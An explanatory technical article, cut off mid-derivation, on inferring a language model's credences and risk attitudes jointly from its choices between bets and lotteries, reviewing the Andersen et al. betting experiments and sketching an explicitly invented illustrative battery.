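# Estimating a language model's risk preferences and beliefs together from its choices

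## Why a bet does not reveal a belief on its own

Belief elicitation measures how probable a decision maker thinks an event is. Economists and psychologists developed it for people, and researchers now apply it to large language models because these models make or recommend decisions with uncertain outcomes. For example, a medical model that fails to ask a follow-up question may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may give heavy weight to not bothering the patient, and a developer would fix these two faults differently. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also notes that if we simply ask the model for a probability, its answer may be unrelated to any decision it makes.

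The alternative is to infer the belief from choices, especially bets. The more likely someone thinks rain is, the more they will presumably pay for a ticket that wins if it rains, but the price also depends on how they feel about risk. A cautious buyer who expects rain may offer the same amount as a bold one who doubts it. Experimental economists separate the two by measuring people's risk attitudes on gambles with known odds, then using the results to correct the beliefs they infer from bets. In 2026, several research groups applied parts of this method to language models.

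### Credences, utilities and choices

A credence, written p, is a degree of belief that an event will happen, from 0 (certain it won't) to 1 (certain it will). An objective lottery is a gamble whose chances are stated in the question, such as a 50% chance of $100. In an event bet, the payoff depends on an event with no stated chance, such as whether a certain bill becomes law by June, so the chooser has to supply the probability.

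Expected utility theory links credences to choices. It assigns each amount of money x a utility u(x), which is the value of that amount to the chooser. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility. For an event bet, the probabilities are the chooser's own credences.

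Utility need not rise in proportion to money. If the second $50 is worth less to someone than the first, that person will prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. Economists call this risk aversion. A common way to model it is the power utility function, u(x) = x^(1-r), which Holt and Laury (2002) used in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* to classify people by their choices between lotteries. The number r measures utility curvature, or how fast the value of extra money falls. A chooser is risk neutral if r is 0, risk averse if r is above 0, and risk seeking if r is below 0. At r = 0.5, utility is the square root of the amount, so $100 has a utility of 10 and $25 has a utility of 5. An even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5, so it is worth the same as a sure $25.

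In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed inferring credences from choices. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) sets out the method. If a chooser finds a sure outcome m exactly as attractive as a bet that gives a good outcome b if an event happens and a bad outcome w if it does not, then their credence in the event is p = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)), where u is their utility function. A researcher can use this formula to calculate p only if they already know u.

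To apply this to a language model, researchers treat its answers as choices. They describe two options, the model names one, and they use the recorded answers as they would a person's decisions. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) judges the model's choices by how closely they fit expected utility maximization, without assuming that the model performs any particular calculation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) restricts the answer to a single token, the unit of text that a model produces in one step, and treats that token as the model's revealed preference. A credence in this sense summarises a pattern of choices without specifying what happens inside the model.

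Yamin and colleagues regard any specific utility function for a language model as a strong assumption that is hard to justify, and add that an experimenter can hardly offer a model a credible incentive. Holt and Laury found that incentives matter for people. When they multiplied the payoffs in their lotteries by 20, 50 and 90, people's choices barely changed when the money was hypothetical, but people who stood to receive it became much more risk averse. The dollars in a prompt are usually hypothetical, so a value of r estimated from them may not carry over to an agent that controls real funds.

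### One answer, many credences

Suppose that a researcher offers a model a bet that pays $100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and sets a series of sure sums against it. The model takes the bet against every sum below $36 and takes the money against every sum above $36. At $36 it is indifferent. Under power utility with r below 1, the losing outcome has a utility of zero, so indifference means:

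36^(1-r) = p × 100^(1-r)

Dividing both sides by 100^(1-r) gives p = 0.36^(1-r). In general, p = c^(1-r), where c is the sure sum divided by the prize.

A researcher who assumes risk neutrality sets r = 0 and gets a credence of 0.36, which is the raw credence. The corrected credence allows for the curvature the researcher has measured, and the table shows that it can be very different. The table's last column gives the sure sum that the same chooser would accept in place of an objective lottery with a 50% chance of $100.

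| Curvature r | Label in Holt and Laury | Credence implied by the $36 answer | Sure sum equal to a 50% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | risk neutral | 0.36 | $50.00 |
| 0.3 | slightly risk averse | 0.49 | $37.15 |
| 0.5 | risk averse | 0.60 | $25.00 |
| 0.7 | very risk averse | 0.74 | $9.92 |

With r = 0, the model's credence in the event is below one half, and with r = 0.7 it is close to three in four. All of these values of r are ordinary for people. Holt and Laury gave people ten choices between a safer lottery (paying $2.00 or $1.60) and a riskier one (paying $3.85 or $0.10), with the chance of the higher payoff rising from 10% to 100%. The point at which a person switches to the riskier lottery places r within a range. At these low stakes, 26% of choice patterns fell in the range labelled slightly risk averse, 23% in the one labelled risk averse and 13% in the one labelled very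 risk averse. Even within their risk neutral range, from −0.15 to 0.15, the credence behind the $36 answer could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.42. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve language models they tested were risk averse in a portfolio task, so r = 0 is a poor default for models and would make the estimated credence too low for a bet of this kind.

If r can take any value below 1, the $36 answer is consistent with any credence strictly between 0 and 1. The implied credence approaches 1 as r approaches 1, and approaches 0 as r falls without limit. The formula breaks down when r is 1 or more, because the utility of getting nothing is then minus infinity and the chooser would take a sure cent over any bet that might pay zero. Some people do choose as if r were near or above 1. In the trials with real payoffs twenty times the original, 17% of Holt and Laury's subjects fell in the two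 most cautious classes, where r is at least 0.97.

### Why changing the prize does not help

Repeating the question at other stakes does not show which pair is right. If the prize is X and the matching sure sum is s, indifference requires s^(1-r) = p × X^(1-r), so s/X = p^(1/(1-r)), which does not depend on X. A model that accepts $36 for a bet on $100 will accept $3.60 for a bet on $10 and $3,600 for a bet on $10,000, whether it has r = 0 and p = 0.36 or r = 0.5 and p = 0.60. All the pairs in the table predict the same answer at every stake, so a thousand such bets on the event give no more information about which pair is right than one does. *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) describes this independence from the unit of money as the defining property of the power function.

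Holt and Laury's real-money results show that people do not always have that property, but even with a different utility function, changing the stakes does not in general separate risk preferences from beliefs. Suppose that a utility function u with u(0) = 0 satisfies u(s) = p × u(X) at every stake, where p is the credence. Raising both sides to any positive power k gives an equation of the same form, with utility u^k and credence p^k, that predicts exactly the same indifferences. A researcher can choose between the two descriptions only by assuming one family of utility curves in advance, and that assumption then determines the choice.

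Other kinds of bets are more informative. Suppose the model also values at $16 a bet that pays $100 if the event does *not* happen. If its credences in the event and its opposite add up to 1, then 0.36^(1-r) + 0.16^(1-r) = 1, which holds at r = 0.5 and gives p = 0.60. But a risk-neutral chooser who dislikes betting on unknown chances could also name low prices for both sides, and we cannot distinguish this dislike from curvature in the utility function using event bets alone. Helzner considers a richer set of choices, with several possible outcomes and many options, and does not claim that separating beliefs from utilities is impossible there. However, beliefs and utilities affect a choice only through expected utility, so a change in one can largely offset a change in the other, and realistic amounts of data leave both poorly determined.

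An observer can also infer less about risk aversion from a refusal when the chooser's credence is unknown. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, when the odds are known, an expected utility maximiser who turns down small favourable gambles must be absurdly averse to large ones. *Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2025) repeats the exercise with subjective probabilities and finds that the absurdity disappears. If a risk-averse chooser refuses a bet that wins $30 or loses $20 over some range of wealth, it follows only that the chooser also refuses bets with at least as large a loss and no better a ratio of gain to loss, such as one that wins $60 or loses $40. The chooser might still accept a bet that wins $100 or loses $40. The first refusal may reflect a low credence in winning, so the observer cannot attribute it to the curvature of the chooser's utility function.

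### What lotteries with stated chances add

Objective lotteries allow r to be estimated separately because they do not involve p. If the model is indifferent between $25 and a 50% chance of $100, then 0.25^(1-r) = 0.5, which gives r = 0.5. With this value of r, the $36 answer to the event bet implies a credence of 0.60. If the model were instead indifferent at $50, r would be 0 and the credence would be the unadjusted 0.36.

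Helzner traces the idea from Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty to a 1963 theory by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which gambles combine both. The lottery part of a gamble determines the utilities, and the event part determines the beliefs. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) turned the same logic into a statistical procedure for experiments. It starts from the premise that anyone who infers a probability from a choice must either assume a risk attitude or estimate one.

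A practical design is a choice battery, a planned set of questions with a block of objective lotteries and a block of event bets. The lotteries make r identified, meaning that unlimited data would recover it, and once r is identified the event bets identify p. Real samples are limited, and if the lotteries only narrow r to between 0.3 and 0.5, the $36 answer is consistent with any credence from 0.49 to 0.60. Andersen and colleagues therefore recommend joint estimation, which fits risk attitude and credences in one calculation so that uncertainty about risk attitude widens the error on the credences.

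### Three assumptions behind the correction

The correction applies a measurement from one set of questions to another. This assumes that the same curvature applies to both sets, that the model treats unknown chances as it treats known ones, and that its choices are orderly enough for a researcher to fit a curve to them. Researchers have tested all three assumptions in experiments on students and language models.

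The correction takes r from the lottery choices, so it works only if the same r applies to the event bets. If a model chooses with r = 0.3 among lotteries and with r = 0.5 among event bets, the researcher will report a belief of 0.49 when the right figure is 0.60. The two blocks also need the same starting point for counting money. In an example from Wakker, a chooser who gives up 1 unit of money on average to avoid an even gamble between 200 and 400 has an r of 0.06. If 100,000 units of existing wealth are added to both outcomes, the same degree of caution requires an r of 20. A prompt that mentions a client's savings in one block but not the other could spoil the correction. There is some evidence that preferences measured in one task do not reliably predict choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making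 in Large Language Models*, measured how much models care about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in three cooperation games, although preference models fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others. The study measured social preferences, so it suggests that curvature may also differ between tasks but does not test this directly.

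A model can treat known and unknown chances differently even when curvature is the same for both. Suppose a model with r = 0.5 and a credence of 0.60 dislikes unknown chances, which economists call an ambiguity attitude, and so accepts $25 for the bet instead of $36. The correction then returns a credence of 0.50, because it attributes the lower price to a lower credence. Andersen and colleagues accept that people plausibly have some aversion of this kind, but their estimates leave it out. Whitmeyer also questions whether the chances that an experimenter states for the lotteries are the ones that govern the choice.

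Caution can also come from the weight an agent gives to a chance when it decides, rather than from its utility function. Neth describes Bob, who values money in exact proportion to its amount and believes a coin is fair, but pays no more than 10 cents for a bet that yields a dollar on heads. Ramsey's formula would give Bob a credence of 0.1 in heads. Correcting only for the curvature of a utility function would misdescribe Bob's caution, which comes from this weighting. Lotteries can measure such weights too, provided that the same weights apply to events.

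The $36 in the example assumes orderly choices with a clear switching point. Most people have one. In Holt and Laury's first low-stakes task, only 28 of 212 subjects went back to the safer lottery after choosing the riskier one. With language models, one concern is the layout of the question, since Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another position in the menu can change the value a model assigns to it. Random errors are easier to handle, because a statistical model can include choice sensitivity, a measure of how reliably choices follow differences in expected utility. Helzner assumes that choice sensitivity is the same for lotteries and event bets, and describes this as a substantive assumption that data could contradict.

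## The original experiment: students betting on the 2008 US election

Andersen and colleagues ran an experiment in the week before the US presidential election of November 2008, in which 140 students at the University of Central Florida bet on the election for real money and then chose between objective lotteries. The 2010 working paper gives the results in detail, and the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* published a later version in 2014. Nearly all earlier experiments of this kind had treated subjects as risk neutral. The exception was a study by Theo Offerman and colleagues, which used a calibration curve.

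### The bets and the lotteries

Each student began with the Eyes Test, 36 questions that ask what a person is thinking from a picture of their eyes. Seven bets followed. Three concerned coloured balls in a bingo cage, and the paper leaves them aside. The other four were on these events:

- a randomly chosen man in the room would score higher on the Eyes Test than a randomly chosen woman
- a Democrat would win the presidency
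- the winner would lead the popular vote by at least 5 percentage points
- the winner would lead it by at least 10 points

The students then made 45 choices between pairs of lotteries, in three blocks of 15 with prizes up to $1, $10 and $100. The bets also paid between $0 and $100, so the lotteries measured risk attitude over the same range of money. For each student, the experimenters picked one bet and one lottery choice at random and paid them out. Students earned about $90 on average, with a low of $3 and a high of $205.

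The students moved a slider to report a probability between 0% and 100%, rather than choosing between a bet and sure sums as in the $36 example. A scoring rule, which is a formula based on the reported probability and the outcome, set their payoffs. Half of the students faced a quadratic rule and half a linear one. If q is the report, written as a number from 0 to 1, the quadratic rule pays 100 − 100(1−q)² dollars if the event happens and 100 − 100q² dollars if it does not. The linear rule pays 100q dollars if the event happens and 100(1−q) dollars if it does not.

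| Report | Quadratic rule: event happens / does not | Linear rule: event happens / does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 / $75 | $50 / $50 |
| 75% | $93.75 / $43.75 | $75 / $25 |
| 100% | $100 / $0 | $100 / $0 |

A report is therefore a choice among 101 bets, one for each whole percentage. Under both rules, a report of 50% pays the same whatever happens, so it appeals to people who dislike risk.

### What a report implies about a credence

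The payoff is a if the event happens and b if it does not. A student with credence p picks the report q that maximises expected utility, p·u(a) + (1−p)·u(b). At the best report, a small change in q brings no further gain, so the derivative of expected utility with respect to q is zero.

Under the quadratic rule, a rises at the rate 200(1−q) and b falls at the rate 200q. Writing u′(x) for the utility of one more dollar at x, the condition is:

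p·u′(a)·200(1−q) = (1−p)·u′(b)·200q

Rearranging gives the odds that the student assigns to the event:

p/(1−p) = [q/(1−q)] × [u′(b)/u′(a)]

With power utility, the last factor is (a/b)^r. For a risk-neutral student, this factor is 1 and the report equals the credence. At r = 0.5, a report of 75% implies odds of 3 × (93.75/43.75)^0.5 = 4.39, or a credence of about 81%. The student's report is closer to 50% than their credence, and the factor corrects for this.

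Under the linear rule, a rises and b falls at the same constant rate, so the factor q/(1−q) drops out of the condition:

p/(1−p) = u′(b)/u′(a) = [q/(1−q)]^r

The same report of 75% at r = 0.5 now implies odds of 3^0.5 = 1.73, or a credence of about 63%, so the report is more extreme than the credence. A risk-neutral student would report 0% or 100% under this rule, and risk aversion moves the report toward 50%. The report equals the credence when r is 1 and is closer to 50% than the credence when r is above 1.

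Andersen and colleagues write that both rules lead risk-averse subjects to report closer to 50%, so a correction should move the estimates away from 50%. This is right for the quadratic rule. Under the linear rule, risk-averse subjects do report closer to 50% than a risk-neutral subject, who would report 0% or 100%. But they don't report closer to 50% than their own credence if their relative risk aversion (the measure of caution given by r in power utility) is below 1, as all the students' estimated values were.

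### From choices to estimates

Andersen and colleagues wanted to let relative risk aversion change with the stakes, which power utility does not allow. They therefore used the expo-power function, as Holt and Laury had:

u(x) = [1 − exp(−α·x^(1−r))] / α

Relative risk aversion is now r + α(1−r)·x^(1−r). It equals r when x is zero, and rises with x if α is positive and r is below 1. As α approaches zero, the utility function reduces to power utility.

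Given trial values of r and α, a researcher can calculate the expected utility of both lotteries in a pair. The model does not assume that the student always picks the better one. Let L and R be the expected utilities of the left and right lotteries, each divided by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. The probability of choosing the right lottery is:

exp(R/μ) / [exp(L/μ) + exp(R/μ)]

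The number μ is choice noise, the inverse of choice sensitivity. If μ is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss. The estimate of μ from the lotteries is 0.07, so a student picks a lottery with an advantage of 0.07 about 73% of the time.

The bets need one more unknown, the credence p. For trial values of p, r and α, each of the 101 possible reports has an expected utility V, scaled in the same way. The probability that a student makes one particular report q is:

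exp(V(q)/μ) / [exp(V(0%)/μ) + exp(V(1%)/μ) + … + exp(V(100%)/μ)]

Joint estimation finds the values of r, α, μ and p that maximize the sum of the log probabilities of all the lottery choices and reports. For each event there are about 6,300 lottery choices and 140 reports, so the lotteries largely determine the utility function. A fuller version of the model lets risk attitudes and credences vary with sex, age, grades and graduate status.

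The lottery choices gave estimates of r = 0.30 and α = 0.03. Relative risk aversion rose with the amount of money, from 0.49 at $25 to 0.61 at $50, 0.71 at $75 and 0.81 at $100. The data rejected power utility, which has constant relative risk aversion, over this range. A researcher who measured risk attitude on $1 lotteries and applied it to $100 bets would therefore have corrected too little for risk aversion.

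### Raw and corrected credences

The table compares the average reports with the corrected credences under two theories of choice. The last column uses rank-dependent utility, which allows for people weighting stated chances unevenly.

| Event | Average report | Corrected, expected utility | Corrected, rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man outscores woman on the Eyes Test | 43% | 42% | 42% |
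| Democrat wins the presidency | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

The estimated beliefs are close to the reports near 50% but differ a good deal from the two more extreme ones. Under expected utility, the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 87% for a Democratic win and 11% to 25% for a 10-point lead. Neither interval contains the average report for its event, though the interval for a 5-point lead contains its average report.

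Andersen and colleagues find the average report of 71% puzzling, because opinion that week strongly favoured Barack Obama and prices on the Iowa prediction market implied a chance of about 85%. Correcting for risk aversion brings the students' estimates closer to the market's. This is weak support for the correction, since students need not agree with traders, and Andersen and colleagues argue that market prices need correcting for risk aversion too. The election result doesn't settle the question either, because Obama's win by about 7 points fits the raw figures as well as the corrected ones.

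### How much of the correction is risk aversion?

To check these estimates, the next table applies the two conditions derived above to the average report under each rule, using the estimated utility function with r = 0.30 and α = 0.03. An average only roughly represents 70 separate reports, but it is good enough to show the direction.

| Event | Quadratic rule: report → implied credence | Linear rule: report → implied credence | Published estimate, expected utility |
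|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes Test | 43% → 40% | 43% → 46% | 42% |
| Democrat wins | 69% → 77% | 74% → 65% | 80% |
| Lead of 5 points | 59% → 63% | 58% → 55% | 62% |
| Lead of 10 points | 28% → 20% | 29% → 37% | 18% |

The linear-rule reports should move toward 50%, but the published estimates, which pool both groups, move away from it. For the two extreme events, the estimates are even farther from 50% than the quadratic-rule figures. Risk aversion alone cannot produce this pattern.

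Choice noise probably accounts for much of the difference. Reports must lie between 0% and 100%, so someone who wants to report 90% has more room to err downward than upward, and random errors pull the average toward the middle. The paper gives a separate noise estimate for only one betting task, the 5-point lead, where it is 0.23. Suppose students with power utility, r = 0.5 and a credence of 80% choose with that much noise. Their best report is 74% under the quadratic rule and 94% under the linear rule, but their average reports would be about 61% and 64%. Noise of this size would also explain why the two groups gave such similar reports, even though the conditions without noise predict a large gap.

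So part of the apparent correction for risk attitude is actually a correction for error, and it depends on the statistical model being right about which reports are errors. The main estimates assign a single credence for each event to everyone who faced the same scoring rule. Reports on the presidency had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, and some of that spread must have been genuine disagreement. A model with one shared credence treats this disagreement as noise and compensates by pushing the estimate outward. Some of the spread may also arise because one person's credence is itself a distribution, as *Inferring Beliefs as Subjectively Uncertain Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) proposed.

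The noise estimates are also relevant to Helzner's assumption that choice sensitivity is the same for lotteries and event bets. In this experiment, estimated noise was three times as high for the event bets as for the lotteries, but the confidence interval for the bets, 0.03 to 0.43, includes the lottery estimate of 0.07.

Andersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two scoring rules after the correction, and recommend the linear rule because it is easier to explain. The evidence that the rules give similar results is thin, because the test is so imprecise that it could miss a large difference. In the detailed estimates for the 5-point lead, the reference group (men aged 22 or under with ordinary grades, not in graduate school, facing the quadratic rule) has a credence of 77%. If we take that figure as given, the confidence interval for the effect of the linear rule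 allows a credence anywhere from 34% to 93% for similar men who faced the linear rule.

### Two theories of choice, two beliefs

Rank-dependent utility keeps the utility function but replaces probabilities with decision weights. In a bet with two outcomes, the better one, which has probability p, gets a weight of w(p), and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). Andersen and colleagues used w(p) = p^γ, which reduces to expected utility when γ = 1. They estimated γ = 0.72, which gives an even chance of the better prize a weight of 0.61, so these students were somewhat optimistic about lotteries. Fitting the same choices with this optimism requires a more curved utility function, with r = 0.49 and α = 0.07.

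The lottery data favour rank-dependent utility, and a likelihood ratio test decisively rejected expected utility. For the presidency, correcting the reports under expected utility adds 9 percentage points to the inferred belief, and switching to rank-dependent utility adds another 13. For the 10-point lead, the two steps add 10 and 13 points. The choice of theory therefore changes the inferred beliefs more than the initial correction does. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, which reports an earlier experiment, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009) had already called inferred beliefs fragile for this reason.

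The rank-dependent estimates are also much less certain. The lower end of the interval for the probability of a Democratic win is 75%, below the expected utility estimate of 80%, and the authors could not compute a reliable upper end. They warn that the decision weights jump at a report of 50%, where the better and worse outcomes swap, and that strong weighting can then ruin the estimation.

The 93% is doubtful for another reason. For reports above 50%, the quadratic-rule condition is the same as under expected utility, with w(p) in place of p. With the published parameters, the average quadratic-rule report of 69% implies a decision weight of 0.77, and p^0.72 = 0.77 gives a credence of about 70%, compared with 77% under expected utility. The credence is lower because someone who overweights the better prize reports more boldly, so the same report reflects a weaker belief. For the 10-point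 lead, the credence is 25% under rank-dependent utility and 20% under expected utility. In both cases probability weighting should bring the credence closer to 50%, but the published estimates move away from it. Noise might explain part of the discrepancy, but the paper does not show how. Until someone does, the figures of 93% and 5% are poor evidence even about the direction in which probability weighting changes a belief.

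### What uncertainty about risk attitude costs

Andersen and colleagues used the 5-point lead to measure how much joint estimation increases the standard error of a credence. When they estimated all the parameters together, the credence was 0.730 with a standard error of 0.079. They then fixed every other parameter at its best estimate and fitted only the credence. It stayed at 0.730, but its standard error fell to 0.054, which narrowed the approximate 95% interval from 58–88% to 62–84%.

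The paper calls this effect quantitatively small, but it is more than half of the variance, and it arises in a sample with thousands of lottery choices. A researcher who measures risk attitude with a handful of questions and treats the answer as exact would understate the error by more. But the exercise fixed the noise parameters as well as r and α, so risk attitude alone accounts for only part of the change. The paper does not explain why the credence for the same event is 0.730 here and 0.62 in the main results. The higher figure may come from the version of the model with personal characteristics, where the estimates are less precise.

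In a second exercise, raising r by 0.05 with everything else fixed lowered the credence to 0.728, and reducing r by 0.05 raised it to 0.735. If r measured risk aversion, both changes would be in the wrong direction, because under either rule a given report above 50% implies a higher credence when the person is more risk-averse.

The explanation lies in the expo-power function, under which relative risk aversion is r + α(1−r)·x^(1−r). If α stays fixed, a higher r increases the first term but reduces the second. With α = 0.03, moving r from 0.30 to 0.35 raises relative risk aversion at $10 from 0.41 to 0.44, but lowers it at $75 from 0.73 to 0.67. The two effects cancel at about $30. A quadratic-rule report between 20% and 80% pays at least $36 whatever happens, and a linear-rule report between 30% and 70% pays at least $30. A higher r therefore made the modelled student less cautious over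 the payoffs that mattered for most reports, and the credence fell as it should. The condition gives a shift of roughly 0.004 for a quadratic-rule report of 60%, which is consistent with the small size of the change. A sensible sensitivity test for this utility function would change r and α together, in combinations that fit the lottery choices about equally well.

### A comparison group that needs no correction

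Nobody knows what the students in the election study really believed, so their corrected credences can't be checked against their true ones. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, partly addressed this problem. They ran the quadratic rule on two groups who saw the same evidence. One group earned dollars, and the other earned points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $50. When the only possible prizes are $50 and nothing, the curvature of the utility function makes no difference. An expected utility maximiser wants the highest chance of winning, and under the quadratic rule they get it by reporting their credence. The linear rule would be useless here, because everyone would report 0% or 100%.

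The subjects watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin for ten turns and then bet on the colour of one ball. The money group had 68 people and the points group had 70, spread over four sessions with different mixtures of balls. Reports were on average 14.2 percentage points away from 50% in the money group and 18.7 in the points group, a statistically significant difference. Risk aversion seems to pull quadratic-rule reports toward 50%, as the condition predicts.

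Harrison and colleagues then corrected the money group's reports by joint estimation. The lottery choices came from other people in the same student population and gave r = 0.61 with power utility. In the second session, the money group's average report was 59.7%, the corrected credence was 62%, and the points group's average report was 65.8%. The correction therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the two groups' averages. In all four sessions, the corrected credence was statistically indistinguishable from the points group's average, which Harrison and colleagues take as support for both methods. But the standard errors were between 9 and 12 percentage points. The interval for the second session runs from 40% to 84%, so it also contains the uncorrected average of 59.7%.

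## Betting at posted odds, and a worked battery for a language model

Few people have faced a scoring rule, but many have seen a bookmaker post odds and take bets on either side. *Inferring beliefs as subjectively imprecise probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2011; in print 2012) replaced the probability report with a series of such bets.

### Nine bookmakers and a cage of balls

The experiment took place in October 2008 with 97 students at the same university as the election study, and used a similar set of 45 lottery choices. An assistant then uncovered a bingo cage of 60 orange and white ping-pong balls, turned it for about 10 seconds and covered it again, so nobody could count the balls. The students bet on the colour of one ball from the cage. Each session used three cages, with a low, a medium and a high number of orange balls, and the sessions used six different mixtures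 in total.

For every cage, nine betting houses offered different odds. The first house paid $10 for each dollar on orange and $1.11 for each dollar on white, and the second paid $5 for each dollar on orange. The screen also showed the odds as a house probability, which is one dollar divided by the payout, so orange had a house probability of 10% at the first house and 20% at the second. Students bet a separate stake on one color at each house, and a die roll decided which house's bet would count. A student should bet on orange where it pays well and switch to white where orange pays too little, so the switching point gives information about the student's credence.

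As in the election study, the estimation used expo-power utility and a single likelihood for lotteries and bets. The lottery choices gave r = 0.48 and α = 0.083, so relative risk aversion rose from 0.52 at $1 to 0.95 at $100. The next table compares the estimated credences in orange with the true chances, which the experimenters knew.

| Orange balls out of 60 | True chance | Estimated credence | 95% confidence interval |
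|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.000 to 0.029 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.369 | 0.335 to 0.403 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.556 | 0.533 to 0.579 |
| 33 | 0.55 | 0.548 | 0.534 to 0.562 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 0.710 | 0.624 to 0.795 |
| 48 | 0.80 | 0.718 | 0.668 to 0.767 |

Andersen and colleagues describe the last four estimates as relatively close to the true chances, but only the intervals for 33 and 45 balls contain the true chance. Students saw a cage for only 10 seconds and may have misjudged it, so this does not show that the method failed. Still, it is hard to believe that 6 orange balls left students almost certain of white while 12 gave them a credence of 0.37 in orange.

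These estimates assume that everyone who saw a cage had the same credence. The study's main innovation was to estimate a distribution of credences instead. Each credence is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1, where z is drawn from a normal distribution. For each student, a computer calculates the likelihood of the observed choices at 100 draws of z and averages the results. It then uses these averages to search for the mean and standard deviation of z that best fit the data.

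Allowing for disagreement changed some results greatly. For the cage with 6 orange balls, the average credence estimated from the same choices moved from far below the true chance to significantly above it. For 30 balls, the average was 0.54 and the standard deviation only 0.003. The election study's assumption of one shared credence per event is therefore more doubtful for unlikely events than for those near 50%.

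As in the election study, the spread may reflect disagreement between students or each student's own uncertainty. Under expected utility, we cannot tell the two apart from one person's bets, because someone who gives equal weight to credences of 0.60 and 0.70 bets exactly like someone with a credence of 0.65.

### Which way the correction goes

Power utility gives a simple formula for these bets. Let π be the house probability at which the bettor switches sides. A dollar on orange pays 1/π dollars or nothing, and a dollar on white pays 1/(1−π) dollars or nothing. With r below 1, a bettor with credence p in orange is indifferent when:

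p × (1/π)^(1-r) = (1−p) × (1/(1−π))^(1-r)

Rearranging gives p/(1−p) = [π/(1−π)]^(1-r). If odds(p) stands for p/(1−p), this is:

odds(p) = odds(π)^(1-r)

A risk-neutral bettor switches at their own credence. For a bettor with r = 0.5, a switch at 0.80 means odds(π) = 4, so odds(p) = 2 and the credence is 0.67. The switching point is more extreme than the credence because the more likely side is also the safer bet. At a house probability of 0.80, orange pays $1.25 and white pays $5, and a cautious bettor accepts the poor payout on orange for a better chance of winning something.

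The correction therefore moves the estimate toward 50%, whereas the correction for the quadratic scoring rule moves it away from 50%. The table applies each formula to the same raw credence at r = 0.5.

| Form of the bet | Corrected credence when the raw credence is 0.80 | Corrected credence when the raw credence is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum in place of a $100 bet | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Quadratic scoring rule | 0.87 | 0.13 |
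| Linear scoring rule | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Switch at posted odds | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The exponent is r for the linear rule and 1 − r for posted odds, so the last two rows match only because r is 0.5. To tell whether a risk-averse bettor's raw credence is too high or too low, a researcher needs to know the form of the bet.

In the betting study, women's estimated credence with 12 orange balls was about 0.42, compared with 0.37 for men. The posted-odds formula may explain part of this difference. Women had a significantly higher r, meaning they were more risk-averse, and the formula would give the more risk-averse group a credence closer to 50% even if both groups had placed identical bets.

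The formula also applies only if the bettor must take a side. If bettors can keep their dollar instead, then at π = 0.80 and r = 0.5 they bet on orange only if their credence in orange is above 0.89, and on white only if it is below 0.55. A bettor with a credence of 0.67 would decline both bets, so the instructions must make clear whether refusal is possible.

Another version lets the bettor split the dollar. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses this calculation in Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark, to turn a model's predicted probability into bets at market prices. A risk-neutral bettor puts everything on one side. At r = 1, the bettor divides the dollar in proportion to their credence, whatever the prices. If the prices of the two sides add up to $1 and a is the share placed on the event, the best split for any r between 0 and 1 satisfies odds(p) = odds(π)^(1-r) × odds(a)^r. The benchmark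 computes the bet from a probability and a chosen r. Belief elicitation uses the same formula to infer the probability from the bet, which requires a measured r.

### A small battery for a language model

The following battery and its answers are invented for illustration. No published study appears to have run the complete design on a language model. Abels and colleagues came close. They estimated preferences together with several kinds of error, including limited planning and a tendency to repeat earlier actions, but they used choices in cooperation games and did not infer credences from bets.

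In the lottery block, the model chooses between a stated chance of $100 and each of a series of sure sums. Suppose it is indifferent at $25 when the chance is 50% and at $64 when the chance is 80%. The first answer gives r = 0.5, as before. The second requires 0.64^(1-r) = 0.8, which also gives r = 0.5, so one power function fits both lotteries. A second answer of $70 would have implied r = 0.37 and cast doubt on the power function.

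Two matching answers do not rule out probability weighting. Suppose the model gives a chance p the weight p^γ, as in the rank-dependent estimates for the election study. A model with r = 0.64 and γ = 0.72 would give the same answers of $25 and $64 as a model with r = 0.5 and no weighting, and both would accept $36 for a bet on an event with a credence of 0.60. The lotteries and the event bet all depend on the ratio (1−r)/γ, so the correction still returns 0.60 if the model weights events as it weights stated chances. This is a good reason to use the same prizes and form in both blocks.

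The event block offers $100 if a certain bill becomes law by June, against another series of sure sums. Choice probabilities follow the same formula as in the election study, known as the logit rule. If s is the sure sum and λ is choice sensitivity, the probability that the model takes the gamble is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [q − (s/100)^(1-r)]))

Here q is the stated chance for a lottery and the unknown credence p for the event bet. The sure sum is divided by 100 so that $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1. With λ = 10, r = 0.5 and p = 0.60, the event bet has an expected utility of 0.60 and a sure $25 has a utility of 0.50. The difference times λ is 1, so the model takes the bet with probability 0.73.

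Let y be 1 if the model takes the gamble and 0 if it takes the money. The joint log-likelihood is:

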